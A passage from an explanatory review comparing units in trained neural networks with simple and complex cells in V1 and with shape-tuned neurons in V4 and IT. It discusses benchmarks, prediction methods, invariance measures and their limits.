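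Training a network to predict video produced both simple and complex units, many of them direction-selective. In *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway*, Singer, Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained four convolutional stages in turn. The first stage predicts the next frame of a nature film from the previous five, and each later stage predicts the activity of the stage below. Units in the second stage were mostly simple, and those in the third and fourth were increasingly complex. Of 95 simple-like units, 60 per cent had a direction index of at least 0.5, compared with 19 per cent of 205 complex-like units.

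The F1/F0 ratios had two peaks, but Singer and colleagues pooled three stages in one histogram, so the peaks may partly reflect differences between the stages. They also excluded units with ratios above 1 if a Gabor filter did not fit their receptive fields, but applied no such condition to units with ratios below 1. The direction index had peaks near both ends of its range. These peaks do not prove that there are two classes either, because units of different shapes can have indices near 1, as the table of Lindeberg's values shows.

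The controls are stronger evidence that frame order matters. With shuffled training clips, simple-like units fell to about 4 per cent of their original number and complex-like units to about 13 per cent. When the network had to reproduce the current frame instead of predicting the next, about 2 per cent of the simple-like units and none of the complex-like units remained.

A single grating cannot show whether a unit responds to the motion of a whole pattern, because only the part of an edge's motion at right angles to the edge is visible through a small window. Singer and colleagues therefore used plaids, each made of two gratings that drift in different directions. A component-selective unit responds when either grating moves in its preferred direction, so its tuning curve has two peaks, while a pattern-selective unit responds when the plaid as a whole moves in its preferred direction, so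 its curve has one. Only 3 of the 37 direction-selective units in the fourth stage were pattern-selective. Adding sideways camera movement to the training films raised the number of pattern-selective units in the whole network to 19, some of them in the second and third stages.

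## Comparing early layers with neurons in primary visual cortex

Image classifiers and video models both contain units that resemble simple or complex cells, but a layer with such units can still be a poor model of V1. It could have the two kinds in the wrong proportions, or its complex units could all prefer wider stripes than real complex cells do. To compare whole layers with V1, some researchers measure the same properties in units and neurons and compare the distributions. Others use a layer's units to predict the responses of recorded neurons. The two methods can rank the same layers differently.

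### Treating a layer as a piece of cortex

In *Multi-scale hierarchical neural network models that bridge from single neurons*, Marques, Schrimpf and DiCarlo (2021) compared distributions for 736 candidate models of macaque V1. Each candidate combined one layer of a trained network with an assumption about how much of the visual field the network's input covers. The 13 networks included AlexNet, VGG-19, several ResNets and an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

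The comparison requires assuming how many degrees of visual angle the network's input spans, because physiologists measure stripes and receptive fields in degrees, while the input has only a size in pixels. If an input 224 pixels wide spans 8 degrees, a filter whose stripes repeat every 7 pixels responds most strongly to 4 cycles per degree. If the input spans 4 degrees, the same filter responds most strongly to 8 cycles per degree. Marques and colleagues tried four fields of view between 4 and 10 degrees and many early and intermediate layers. Their candidates included 632 from convolution layers and 104 from pooling layers.

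They then repeated published V1 experiments on each candidate. They drew units at random, regardless of channel, much as an electrode encounters neurons. All the units had receptive fields centred within 0.15 degrees of one point, and each draw contained as many units as the original study had neurons. They repeated the draw 1,000 times to see how much the result varied between draws. They showed every grating at eight phases, with which the F1/F0 ratio of a plain rectified filter can vary from 1.53 to 1.66 depending on the starting phase. That is precise enough for comparing distributions.

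Marques and colleagues rescaled each candidate's responses to match macaque V1, which could shift the ratios. They set the median response to a grey screen to 0.82 spikes per second and the median of the units' highest mean responses to 33.8. Any constant added in the rescaling raises F0, as resting activity does. If a rectified filter has an F0 of 2 spikes per second, adding 0.82 lowers its ratio from 1.57 to 1.11. The effect is small for a unit with a typical response, and subtracting the grey-screen response, as they did for some properties, would undo it.

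### Scoring the match between two distributions

For each property, the score is

score = (1 − KS_ME) / (1 − KS_EE)

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the model's units and the recorded neurons. Marques and colleagues calculated KS_ME by dividing this distance by the largest one that any model could produce. KS_EE is the same quantity for two repetitions of the biological experiment, which they estimated by resampling the neurons. A score of 1 means that the units match the neurons as closely as a second sample of neurons would.

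The invented F1/F0 distributions below show what the score leaves out.

| F1/F0 | Neurons | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 30% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 15% | 25% | 0% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 45% | 25% | 50% |

In the table, 55 per cent of the neurons and 75 per cent of candidate A's units have ratios up to 1.5, a gap of 0.20. Candidate B's largest gap is also 0.20, at a ratio of 0.5. The worst possible model would have every unit in the lowest bin, with a gap of 0.70, so KS_ME is 0.20/0.70, or 0.29, for both candidates. If KS_EE is 0.05, both score 0.75, even though candidate A's units are evenly spread and candidate B's are of two pure types with nothing in between. A high score for F1/F0 is therefore no evidence that a layer's units form two classes, and the histogram is still worth plotting.

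### Good matches, but not in one layer

Marques and colleagues scored 22 properties, including preferred orientation, preferred stripe width, receptive field size, suppression by surrounding stimuli and responses to textures. For every property, the best candidate scored above 0.9, and for all but three it scored at least 0.95. F1/F0 was not one of those three, so at least one layer reproduced the macaque distribution of F1/F0 almost as well as a repeat of the experiment would.

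No candidate layer matched every property. Marques and colleagues calculated an overall score by averaging the property scores within each of seven groups and then averaging the groups. The best layer scored 0.81. Some properties were hard to match together. For example, candidates with realistic preferred grating sizes tended to have unrealistic texture modulation (r = −0.59). Receptive field size explained more of the variation in the overall score than any other design choice. Layer depth mattered most for the response selectivity group, which appears to consist of F1/F0 and three measures of responses to textures.

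A hand-built model scored higher, at 0.90. It uses Gabor filters, half of them followed by rectification (simple) and half combined in pairs by the energy model (complex). A further stage divides each response by the activity around it. The comparison favoured this model because Marques and colleagues sampled its preferred orientations, stripe widths and strengths of surround suppression from some of the same published measurements that the benchmark uses, and because they reported the best of 80 versions.

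The result also doesn't show that a good model of V1 needs separate simple and complex channels. An older hand-built model, with Gabor filters on a fixed grid of orientations and sizes, had both types but scored only 0.70. F1/F0 also has little effect on the overall score. It is one of four properties in one of seven groups, so its weight is 1/28, and going from no match to a perfect match would add only 0.036.

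Networks whose best layer scored higher overall also made errors more like people's when recognizing objects (r = 0.79). But the correlation used 52 models that were the 13 networks at four fields of view each, so they were far from independent. The match in response selectivity alone had little or no relation to human-like errors.

### Why a matching distribution does not show matching circuitry

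Rectification can produce two peaks in the F1/F0 histogram of a single population, so a layer and the cortex could have similar histograms merely because both have a threshold. Quite different circuits, such as the energy model and the opposite-sign pair, can also give the same ratio.

Surround suppression is a clear case of V1 and the networks producing the same response with different wiring. Physiologists attribute much of the suppression in V1 to connections between neighbouring neurons and to feedback from later areas. Among their 736 candidates, Marques and colleagues found surround suppression in networks that have neither, so there it can only come from the feed-forward weights.

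A layer can match the neurons on each property separately but differ in how those properties are combined. Suppose half the neurons in a sample are simple, and these are also the only ones narrowly tuned for orientation. A layer with the same proportions would get a perfect score on both properties even if its narrowly tuned units were the complex ones. None of the 22 properties combines F1/F0 with another measure, so ruling this out requires plotting the ratio against orientation tuning for both units and neurons. Tracing the inputs of a few units that scored as complex would reveal more about the circuit than a better histogram would.

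### Predicting neurons from weighted sums of units

Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, did not ask whether single units resemble neurons. They showed photographs and synthetic textures to two awake macaques for 60 milliseconds each, and kept 166 V1 neurons with sufficiently reliable responses. They also ran the images through VGG-19 and predicted each neuron's firing rate from the units of one layer:

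r(x) = exp(w · Φ(x) + b)

Here Φ(x) is the list of the layer's responses to image x, w is a list of weights fitted to that neuron, and b is a constant. The first layer predicted 31 per cent of the variance that the images could explain. This share rose to 51.6 per cent at the fifth convolution layer, conv3_1, and then fell in later layers.

The fit for conv3_1 has 25,600 weights per neuron (256 channels at 10 × 10 positions), far more than the number of images. Cadena and colleagues therefore penalized weights that were large, scattered across positions or spread over many channels. Without these penalties, the layer predicted only 33 per cent. In the penalized fit, 20 of the 256 channels carried 82 per cent of the readout weight on average.

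A weighted sum of a layer's units can fit a complex cell's responses even if no unit in the layer is a complex cell, because equal weights on four simple units with phases a quarter of a cycle apart can approximate one. But if every unit responds equally to a grating at all phases, so does any weighted sum of the units, and the layer cannot predict how a simple cell's response depends on the grating's phase. Good prediction therefore shows that a layer retains the information a neuron's response depends on, but not that any single unit computes that response.

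The search for diverse preferred images found phase-invariant units in conv3_1, which the prediction scores alone could not have revealed. To connect the two kinds of evidence, a researcher could use the fitted weights to identify the 20 or so channels that matter most to each neuron, measure F1/F0 for those channels, and check whether the model predicts complex neurons from complex channels or from simple channels of several phases.

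The best layer also depends on the assumed field of view. When Cadena and colleagues enlarged or shrank the images, the best layer shifted towards the one whose receptive fields matched those of the neurons. Conv3_1, the fifth layer, still gave the best result with images at the original size, but an earlier layer, conv2_2, came close when the images were smaller. The result therefore doesn't show that V1 corresponds to the fifth layer of networks in general.

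A stricter version of the test uses only the single unit that best predicts each neuron, rather than a weighted sum of units. Marques and colleagues ran both versions on 102 macaque neurons. Across their candidates, the overall property score correlated at 0.61 with prediction from weighted sums and at 0.50 with prediction from single units. The methods partly agree, but a layer can do well on one and poorly on another.

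### Networks with simple and complex channels by design

Researchers can also build the two classes into a network and then remove one. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) replaced the first block of a standard network with a fixed model of V1 and trained only the later layers. The resulting VOneNet begins with 512 channels of Gabor filters whose orientations, sizes and stripe widths follow measurements in macaques. Half are simple channels, which apply a ReLU to the filter's output, and half are complex channels, which compute the energy of two filters a quarter of a cycle apart. The model adds random noise with a variance equal to the response to imitate the variability of neurons.

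Dapello and colleagues' front end predicted 37.5 per cent of the variance in macaque V1 responses, more than any network with standard training that they tested. Cadena and colleagues, however, had found that VGG-19 predicts V1 responses better than Gabor filters do. Different filter settings probably explain much of the disagreement, because Dapello and colleagues' figure fell to 29.6 per cent when they used the settings from the earlier study.

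They then trained versions of a ResNet-50 VOneNet that each lacked one of the two cell types. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The corrupted photographs contain noise, blur, fog or similar damage. The adversarial attacks use the network's gradients to find tiny changes to an image that cause errors.

| Removed | Intact photographs | Corrupted photographs | Adversarial attacks |
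|---|---|---|---|
| Complex channels | +0.8 | +0.6 | −4.5 |
| Simple channels | −2.1 | −4.8 | −2.0 |

In *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions*, Baidya, Dapello and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with a smaller network and smaller images. They used 512 channels throughout, so the results cannot be due to a narrower front end. The last column averages their accuracies over 15 kinds of corruption.

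| Front end | Intact photographs | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 256 simple, 256 complex | 52.3% | 24.5% |
| 512 simple | 52.8% | 26.4% |
| 512 complex | 47.9% | 19.2% |
| Ordinary ResNet18 | 58.9% | 23.2% |

On every kind of corruption, the all-simple version was the most accurate, followed by the mixed version and then the all-complex version. Baidya and colleagues report one accuracy per version, with no spread over repeated training, so the half-point difference on intact photographs may be due to chance. The all-complex version's deficit is much larger and fits the earlier experiment.

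The asymmetry probably arises because later layers can make up for missing complex channels but not for missing simple ones. They can produce a complex response by adding simple channels of several phases, as the complex Gabor units of InceptionV1 do, but they can't recover which side of an edge is bright from a complex channel that has discarded it. This would also explain why a network can work without complex channels at the front and still contain complex units in later layers. Measuring F1/F0 in the later layers would test the idea, but neither group did so.

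How much the loss of phase information matters depends on the task. Quaia and Krauzlis (2024), in *Object recognition in primates*, built one model from 7,088 simple units and another from 1,772 complex units, each the sum of four simple units at different phases. A linear classifier using the output of either model distinguished faces from other objects with over 80 per cent accuracy, even with realistic changes of size, orientation and background. Both models used only filters tuned to coarse detail, to approximate peripheral vision. Two categories are also much easier to separate than the 200 that Baidya and colleagues used.

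VOneNets can serve as a positive control for a new measure of phase sensitivity, because the type of each of their 512 channels is known in advance. The noise, which stays on by default even after training, has to be turned off for the test.

### Later designs and the state of the comparison

Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler (2023), in *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*, took a different route. They added four features of the visual system to a ResNet-50, none of which is a division into simple and complex channels:

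- filters with an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround, or the reverse;
- a layer in which each position has its own weights;
- normalization, in which channels suppress one another;
- cortical magnification, which gives the centre of the image more units than its edges.

On the benchmark with 22 properties, combinations of these features raised the score from 0.805 to as much as 0.858, which is higher than any of the 736 candidates but below the hand-built model's 0.90. Response selectivity was the weakest of the seven groups in the unmodified network, at 0.68, and no single feature raised it above 0.71. Cortical magnification improved the prediction of neurons' responses most, but it lowered accuracy in classifying photographs from 61 to 55 per cent, partly because it shrinks objects away from the centre. Adversarial training of the full model improved prediction further, from 0.36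 to 0.43, but the property score fell to 0.83.

Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, added a stage to VOneNets that models the retina and the relay station between eye and cortex. This stage comes before the simple and complex channels and was tuned only to measurements from the relay station. With it, the Gabor channels showed V1-like surround suppression and a nonlinear response to contrast, where they had previously shown little of either. The new networks matched V1 better on most standard benchmarks, although the older VOneNets still predicted V1 responses better. The simple and complex types were still built in by design, so the improvement is not evidence that training produces them.

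*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) casts doubt on how much a high prediction score can reveal. It compares a broad family of current vision models with brain scans of people watching natural videos, and reports that very different models reach comparable scores across the visual cortex. Many are equivalent by the paper's criterion, which is based on how much scores vary between people. Such scans average over many thousands of neurons and so don't separate simple cells from complex ones. Recordings of single neurons might distinguish the models better. But if a benchmark cannot distinguish two designs, a high score on it is no reason to prefer one design's units to the other's as a model of V1 cells.

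### Sorting mouse neurons with fitted networks

The same tools can also be used in the other direction, using a network to classify neurons. Ukita, Yoshida and Ohki (2019), in *Characterisation of nonlinear receptive fields of visual neurons by convolutional neural network*, recorded neurons in the visual cortex of three anaesthetized mice and trained a small convolutional network for each neuron to predict its responses to photographs. They then used these networks to sort the neurons.

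1. Synthesize 100 preferred images for the neuron from independent starting points. Each had to drive the fitted network to more than 99 per cent of the neuron's highest recorded response.
2. Build a simple model, which predicts the response to a photograph from its similarity to one preferred image, namely the one that gives the best predictions.
3. Build a complex model, which compares the photograph with several preferred images that are shifted copies of one another and takes the largest similarity.
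4. Correlate each model's predictions with the neuron's real responses and compute

complexness = 1 − R_simple / R_complex

If the simple model reaches a correlation of 0.40 and the complex model 0.50, complexness is 0.20. If the search finds no shifted copies, the two models are identical and complexness is 0. Ukita and colleagues called neurons with complexness above 0 complex-like and the rest simple.

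Of the 997 classifiable neurons, 258 (26 per cent) were complex-like. Other thresholds for including neurons gave shares between 22 and 36 per cent. In a test on simulated cells, the method correctly identified 89 per cent of the simple cells and 85 per cent of the complex ones. If the same error rates hold for real neurons, some of the 258 are misclassified simple cells, and the true share of complex cells is nearer 20 per cent.

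The selection of neurons may have a larger effect. Ukita and colleagues first dropped more than half of their 2,455 neurons because the networks predicted them poorly. They then dropped others, mostly because their preferred images did not resemble a Gabor filter. If complex cells respond less reliably, as Nguyen and colleagues found in cats, the first step removes too many of them. The second step excludes any neuron with a more complicated preference, regardless of its invariance.

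The search can also miss invariance, because runs from independent starting points tend to end at the same phase if a neuron slightly prefers it. Requiring 99 per cent of the highest response makes such misses more likely. With a cutoff at exactly 0, even a small advantage of the complex model changes the class. Complexness is a continuous measure, and its distribution allows a better comparison of neurons with network units than the two percentages do.

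## Comparing deeper layers with neurons in areas V4 and IT

V4 is a middle stage of the primate pathway for recognizing objects, and the inferotemporal cortex (IT) is a late one. Many V4 neurons respond to a particular curve in an object's outline, and IT neurons respond to more complex shapes, such as faces. Gratings reveal little about such neurons or about units deep in a network. Physiologists instead test a neuron with a set of shapes at several positions and check whether it responds most strongly to the same shapes at each position.

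### Constant response or constant ranking

Position invariance can mean that a neuron responds equally strongly to a shape wherever it appears, or that its responses rank shapes in the same order at every position. Three hypothetical units, tested with a star, a disc and a crescent, show the difference.

| Unit | Star, disc, crescent at the centre | The same shapes after a shift | Change for the star | Correlation |
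|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 6, 2 | 5, 3, 1 | −50% | 1 |
| B | 10, 6, 2 | 10, 11, 12 | none | −1 |
| C | 10, 6, 2 | 10, 3, 2 | none | 0.92 |

In a test that moved only the star, the preferred shape, unit B would appear invariant and unit A sensitive to position. Yet the order of A's responses to the shapes is unchanged, while B now responds least to the star. Goodfellow and colleagues' L/G score and the Stretch-and-Squeeze search both favor a constant response, whereas studies of IT more often look for a constant ranking. By that standard, Zhivago and Arun (2016) found in *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* that IT neurons that responded to fewer shapes were also more invariant to position, size and orientation.

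### AlexNet and the V4 shape set

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, tested AlexNet with 362 images from an earlier study of V4. The images show 51 closed white shapes on a black background, each at up to eight rotations. They tested the unit at the centre of each channel's map, plus every unit in the three fully connected layers. They counted the outputs of convolution, ReLU, pooling and normalization as separate units, for a total of 22,096. The largest shape was 32 pixels wide, so it fit inside the receptive fields of every layer except the first.

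They fitted each unit's responses with a model of V4 neurons that describes a shape by the curvature of its outline at a series of points. Curvature c runs from −1 for a sharp notch to 1 for a sharp point, and a is the point's angular position around the shape's centre. The predicted response to shape i is

Rᵢ = k max over j of [exp(−(cᵢⱼ − μ_c)²/2σ_c²) × exp(−(aᵢⱼ − μ_a)²/2σ_a²)]

where j runs over the points on the outline, μ_c and μ_a are the preferred curvature and angle, σ_c and σ_a set the tolerance for each, and k is a scaling constant. Only the best-matching point counts. Unit 113 of the second convolution layer, for example, had μ_c = 0.9, σ_c = 0.39, μ_a = 134° and σ_a = 22°. A shape with a sharp point (c = 1) at 135 degrees, the upper left, gives 0.97 of the maximum. Rotating the shape so that the point lies at 180 degrees reduces this to 0.11, if no other part of the outline matches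 better.

Pospisil and colleagues tried 16 values of each of the four tuning parameters, or 65,536 combinations, and kept the one whose predictions correlated best with the unit's responses.

About 13 per cent of the units responded to none of the shapes and 7 per cent to only one, which was too few for this analysis. The researchers excluded units whose kurtosis fell outside the range they found in V4, which was 2.9 to 42. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the responses' deviations from their mean, divided by the fourth power of the standard deviation. It is high if a few responses are far from the rest. A unit that responds to only one of the 362 shapes has a kurtosis of 360, and it would have to respond equally to at least nine to fall below the upper limit. The lower limit removes units with very evenly spread responses, since a uniform distribution has a kurtosis of 1.8. The results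 therefore describe only units that already resembled V4 neurons in this respect, and the share of V4-like units in a whole layer is smaller than the published distributions suggest.

From the second convolution layer onwards, the units' median correlation with the curvature model was somewhat higher than the median of 0.48 for 109 V4 neurons. But noise lowers the neurons' correlations, and after correction for this noise the V4 median exceeded that of every layer. In an untrained copy of AlexNet, only about 14 per cent of units had a correlation above 0.5. When Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99 per cent of the correlations fell below 0.07, so the model does not fit just any set of responses.

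### Which units keep their preferences when the shapes move

To measure translation invariance, the researchers moved the shapes sideways in steps of two pixels and calculated

TI = Σ Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Σ SD(pᵢ) SD(pⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the list of responses to all the shapes at position i, and both sums run over all pairs of different positions. With two positions, TI is the ordinary correlation, so the last column of the table of invented units gives their TI. TI is 1 if a shift multiplies all responses by the same positive factor, as in unit A. TI is stricter than a test for constant ranking, since unit C keeps its ranking but has a TI of 0.92.

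The formula gives little weight to positions where the unit barely responds. Suppose unit A also has a third position, near the edge of its field, where its responses are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The three correlations between positions are 1, −1 and −1, which average −0.33, but TI is 0.86. A high TI alone does not show selectivity for shape. If a unit adds up the light in its field, its responses increase with the shape's area at every position and its TI is 1, so the fit to the curvature model is also needed to test selectivity.

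TI rose steadily with depth. Only the fifth convolution layer and the three fully connected layers had a median TI close to or above the median for 39 V4 neurons from a second study. A unit can fit the curvature model well without keeping the same shape preferences when the shapes move. Unit 113 of the second layer had a correlation with the model of nearly 0.8, among the highest in the network. When the shapes were 13 pixels left of centre, its overall response was still 87 per cent of the maximum, but its preferences among them were almost unrelated to those at the centre.

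The V4 neurons' TI scores come from only three to five positions each, which gives the network units an advantage in the comparison. Suppose responses are equally strong at every position, and the correlation between two positions falls linearly with distance, from 1 at zero distance to 0 between the ends of the tested range. TI is then 0.33 with three evenly spaced positions, 0.5 with five and about 0.65 with 51, because closer spacing adds many pairs of nearby positions. Testing the units at the same few positions as the neurons would remove this advantage.

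The unit with the best combination of scores was in the second fully connected layer and had a TI of 0.91 and a curvature correlation of 0.77. The best V4 values were 0.97 and 0.80, but they came from different neurons in different studies, so no single neuron is known to have both.

Pospisil and colleagues also used single units to predict the V4 neurons directly. On held-out shapes, the best unit predicted 53 of the 109 neurons better than the curvature model, and the model was better for the other 56. Only 21 of these differences were significant, and they were split almost evenly between the unit and the model. *Single units in a deep neural network functionally correspond with neurons* (Arend, Han and colleagues, 2018) also reports many one-to-one matches, as a preliminary result. With thousands of units to choose from, some will match a neuron by chance, so testing the chosen unit on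 new images is essential.

### When photographs suggest a different preference

Of 50,000 photographs, those that activated unit 113 most strongly contained lines at one particular orientation, and texture running roughly at right angles to them suppressed the unit. The lines did not have to belong to an object's outline. The unit also responded to shapes with a sharp point at the upper left, because their long edges happen to have that orientation. Its responses to the shapes alone would suggest that it detects the point. All 362 shapes are filled outlines without texture, so tests with them could not distinguish the two explanations.

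In the third to fifth convolution layers, units' preferred photographs matched their preferred shapes more often. One unit preferred the rounded lower edge of light objects, especially dogs' paws, and another preferred pointed tops such as wolves' ears and steeples. In the fully connected layers, the preferred photographs shared much more than an outline. The best photograph activated the most V4-like units in these layers at least four times as strongly as the best shape did, and more than eight times as strongly in the output layer, compared with about twice as strongly in the second to fourth convolution layers.

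For this reason, Pospisil and colleagues recommend units from the middle layers, not the deepest ones, as models of V4. But most units in the third and fourth layers have a lower TI than a typical V4 neuron, so the recommendation applies to individual units that pass both tests, not to the layers as a whole.

### The reviewers' objections

The reviewers, whose comments *eLife* published with the paper, argued that the result was inevitable because natural images had shaped both the network and the visual system. Pospisil and colleagues replied that the monkeys grew up in an animal colony and had probably never seen most of AlexNet's 1,000 categories, and that the network lacks feedback and many other features of the brain. They added that if a V4 property had been missing from the network, people could have called that unsurprising too. This reply is fair because neuroscientists did not agree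 on what V4 neurons encode, and so had no firm basis for a prediction.

The reviewers also considered position invariance unsurprising because convolutional networks are designed to have it. The untrained copy of AlexNet is strong evidence that the design alone doesn't produce it, because the copy has the same convolutions and pooling, but its fully connected units very rarely reached the median TI of the trained ones. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* reports a similar result for recognition by whole networks. Of the many designs tested, only DenseNet-121 was invariant without suitable training, although all could learn to be.

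The objection that the study revealed no new principle is harder to dismiss. Pospisil and colleagues answered that others can trace the wiring of the units they identified and use those units to choose stimuli for recordings. They gave only a preliminary account of the mechanism. Units whose input weights were more uniform across space tended to have a higher TI, but the relationship weakened in higher layers.

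### Position and size tuning compared with IT

Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, compared the last three layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 with published IT recordings. He measured both kinds of invariance. He used tuning curves for one object at many positions or sizes to measure how response strength changes, and correlated the responses to a set of shapes across positions or sizes to test whether the shapes keep the same ranking by response strength.

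| Measure | Kind of invariance | Result compared with IT |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of preferred positions ÷ width of position tuning | Response | Much smaller in both output layers, but similar in AlexNet's second-last and VGG-16's third-last layer |
| Correlation of shape preferences across positions | Ranking | Similar in the last two layers |
| Width of size tuning | Response | Similar, most often about 1 octave (a doubling of size) in AlexNet and 1.5 in IT |
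| Correlation of shape preferences across sizes | Ranking | Lower |

Tripp divided the spread of preferred positions by the tuning width because a network has no fixed number of pixels per degree of visual angle. The small spread in the output layers means nearly all units preferred objects near the centre of the image. This may be because these units represent classes, and training photographs often show the object near the centre. Earlier layers matched IT on this measure, so the small spread is not a general difference between the networks and IT.

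The difference in size invariance is less certain than the table suggests. Tripp compared the units' correlation across sizes with that of a single IT neuron, which he describes as a prototypical example. Published examples are usually clear cases, so an average IT neuron may score lower. For position, he could also refer to population averages from another study. A second test still supports the difference in size invariance, because the example neuron preferred the same size for every shape and few units did. A unit can therefore have realistic size tuning for one object and still lack the size invariance attributed to IT.

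The mismatch was clearer for rotation: most network units' tuning curves had several peaks, whereas IT neurons usually have one preferred orientation for an object. In *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons*, invariance to size and position appeared earlier in the neurons' responses than invariance to rotation and viewpoint, and deep networks showed an analogous order. The same transformations can therefore be difficult for both networks and IT, even if the two don't tolerate them to the same degree.

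### A complex cell for curves

Complex cells tolerate small shifts of a straight edge. *How Invariant Feature Selectivity Is Achieved in Cortex* (Sharpee, 2016) describes evidence that V4 neurons do the same for curved edges. The evidence comes from models fitted to V4 responses to natural films, typically about 30,000 frames per neuron. Each model compares the image with two features at every position, combines the two results, and takes the maximum over a range of positions.

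The two features often followed the same curve. Across the curve, one had a symmetric profile, like a line, and the other an antisymmetric profile, like an edge. This is the energy model's pair of filters, bent into an arc. The pair makes the response tolerant of small shifts across the curve, and taking the maximum over positions makes it tolerant of larger ones.

In Sharpee's simplest explanation, V1 complex cells with different preferred orientations first combine to form a curve detector, which inherits their phase invariance. Curve detectors at different positions then feed one V4 neuron, perhaps through V2. This second step repeats Hubel and Wiesel's pooling scheme with curves in place of straight edges. The fitted models are consistent with this wiring but do not establish that it exists.

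Neurons that preferred tighter curves tolerated a smaller range of positions. This seems to conflict with Zhivago and Arun's finding that more selective neurons are more invariant, but the studies concern different areas and quantities. Sharpee's range describes where a feature can drive the neuron, whereas Zhivago and Arun measured whether shape preferences persisted.

The AlexNet study does not test Sharpee's proposal. Its shapes were always white on black, so the bright side of every edge lay inside the shape, and moving a whole shape does not isolate a change of phase. *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells* describes model neurons that, like macaque V4 neurons, keep their preferred curvature when a shape changes position or size, but it does not test phase either. Pospisil and colleagues' published examples also cannot show whether units that prefer tighter curves are less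 invariant to position. In the fifth convolution layer, the unit that preferred sharp points had a TI of 0.89, and one that preferred gentle curves had 0.85, the reverse of the trend in V4. But both units were chosen as examples because they scored well on TI and curvature.

A direct test would be to replace the straight stripes of a grating with concentric arcs of the unit's preferred curvature and shift them through a full cycle. If the unit responds almost equally to the arcs at every phase, and much more weakly to straight stripes at any phase, it is the curved equivalent of a complex cell. If its inputs already tolerate changes of phase, the invariance arises before the unit, which would fit Sharpee's first step. If the inputs are instead curve detectors with different phases, the unit creates the invariance itself.

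### Later single-unit comparisons

Wang and Ponce, in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), compared single units with monkey neurons by using the response of each to guide image synthesis. They used one generator that makes textures and another that makes whole objects, and counted how often this process raised a neuron's firing.

| Area | Successful searches with textures | Successful searches with objects |
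|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

Units in convolutional networks reached higher activations with textures than with object images in every layer tested, including the final classification layer. In this respect, even the last layers resembled V1 and V4 more than posterior IT. This preference may come partly from the generators, because the texture generator has 4,096 adjustable numbers and the object generator has only 256. The experiments on IT neurons used the same two generators, but a short, noisy search in a neuron may benefit less from the additional adjustable numbers than a noiseless search in a network.

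A feed-forward unit gives one response per image, but a neuron's preference can change during its response, so whether the two match can depend on which part of the neuron's response the researcher counts. Posterior IT neurons responded more to textures at first and more to objects later. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) describes a similar switch in face-selective neurons, which respond to any object at first and then only to faces.

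Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, used IT neurons to predict each network unit, the reverse of the usual test. Networks that predicted about half of the variance in IT responses often contained units that IT neurons could not predict. Predictions between monkeys worked about equally well in both directions, so the method alone does not explain the mismatch.

In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) reduced the mismatch in a ResNet-50 trained without labels by adding a penalty that concentrated one layer's variance in fewer dimensions. The share of the units' variance that 168 IT recording sites could predict rose from 12 to as much as 29 per cent. Prediction in the usual direction, from units to sites, became worse, though Kostousov and colleagues call the loss modest. The harmonic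 mean of the two directions rose from about 20 to 31 per cent, which implies that prediction from units to sites fell from roughly half or more to about a third.

Neither study of reverse prediction measured whether units keep their ranking of shapes when the shapes move. How well IT responses predict a unit doesn't establish whether it has this invariance. Calculating TI separately for well-predicted and poorly predicted units would show whether the invariance is more common among the units that networks share with IT.
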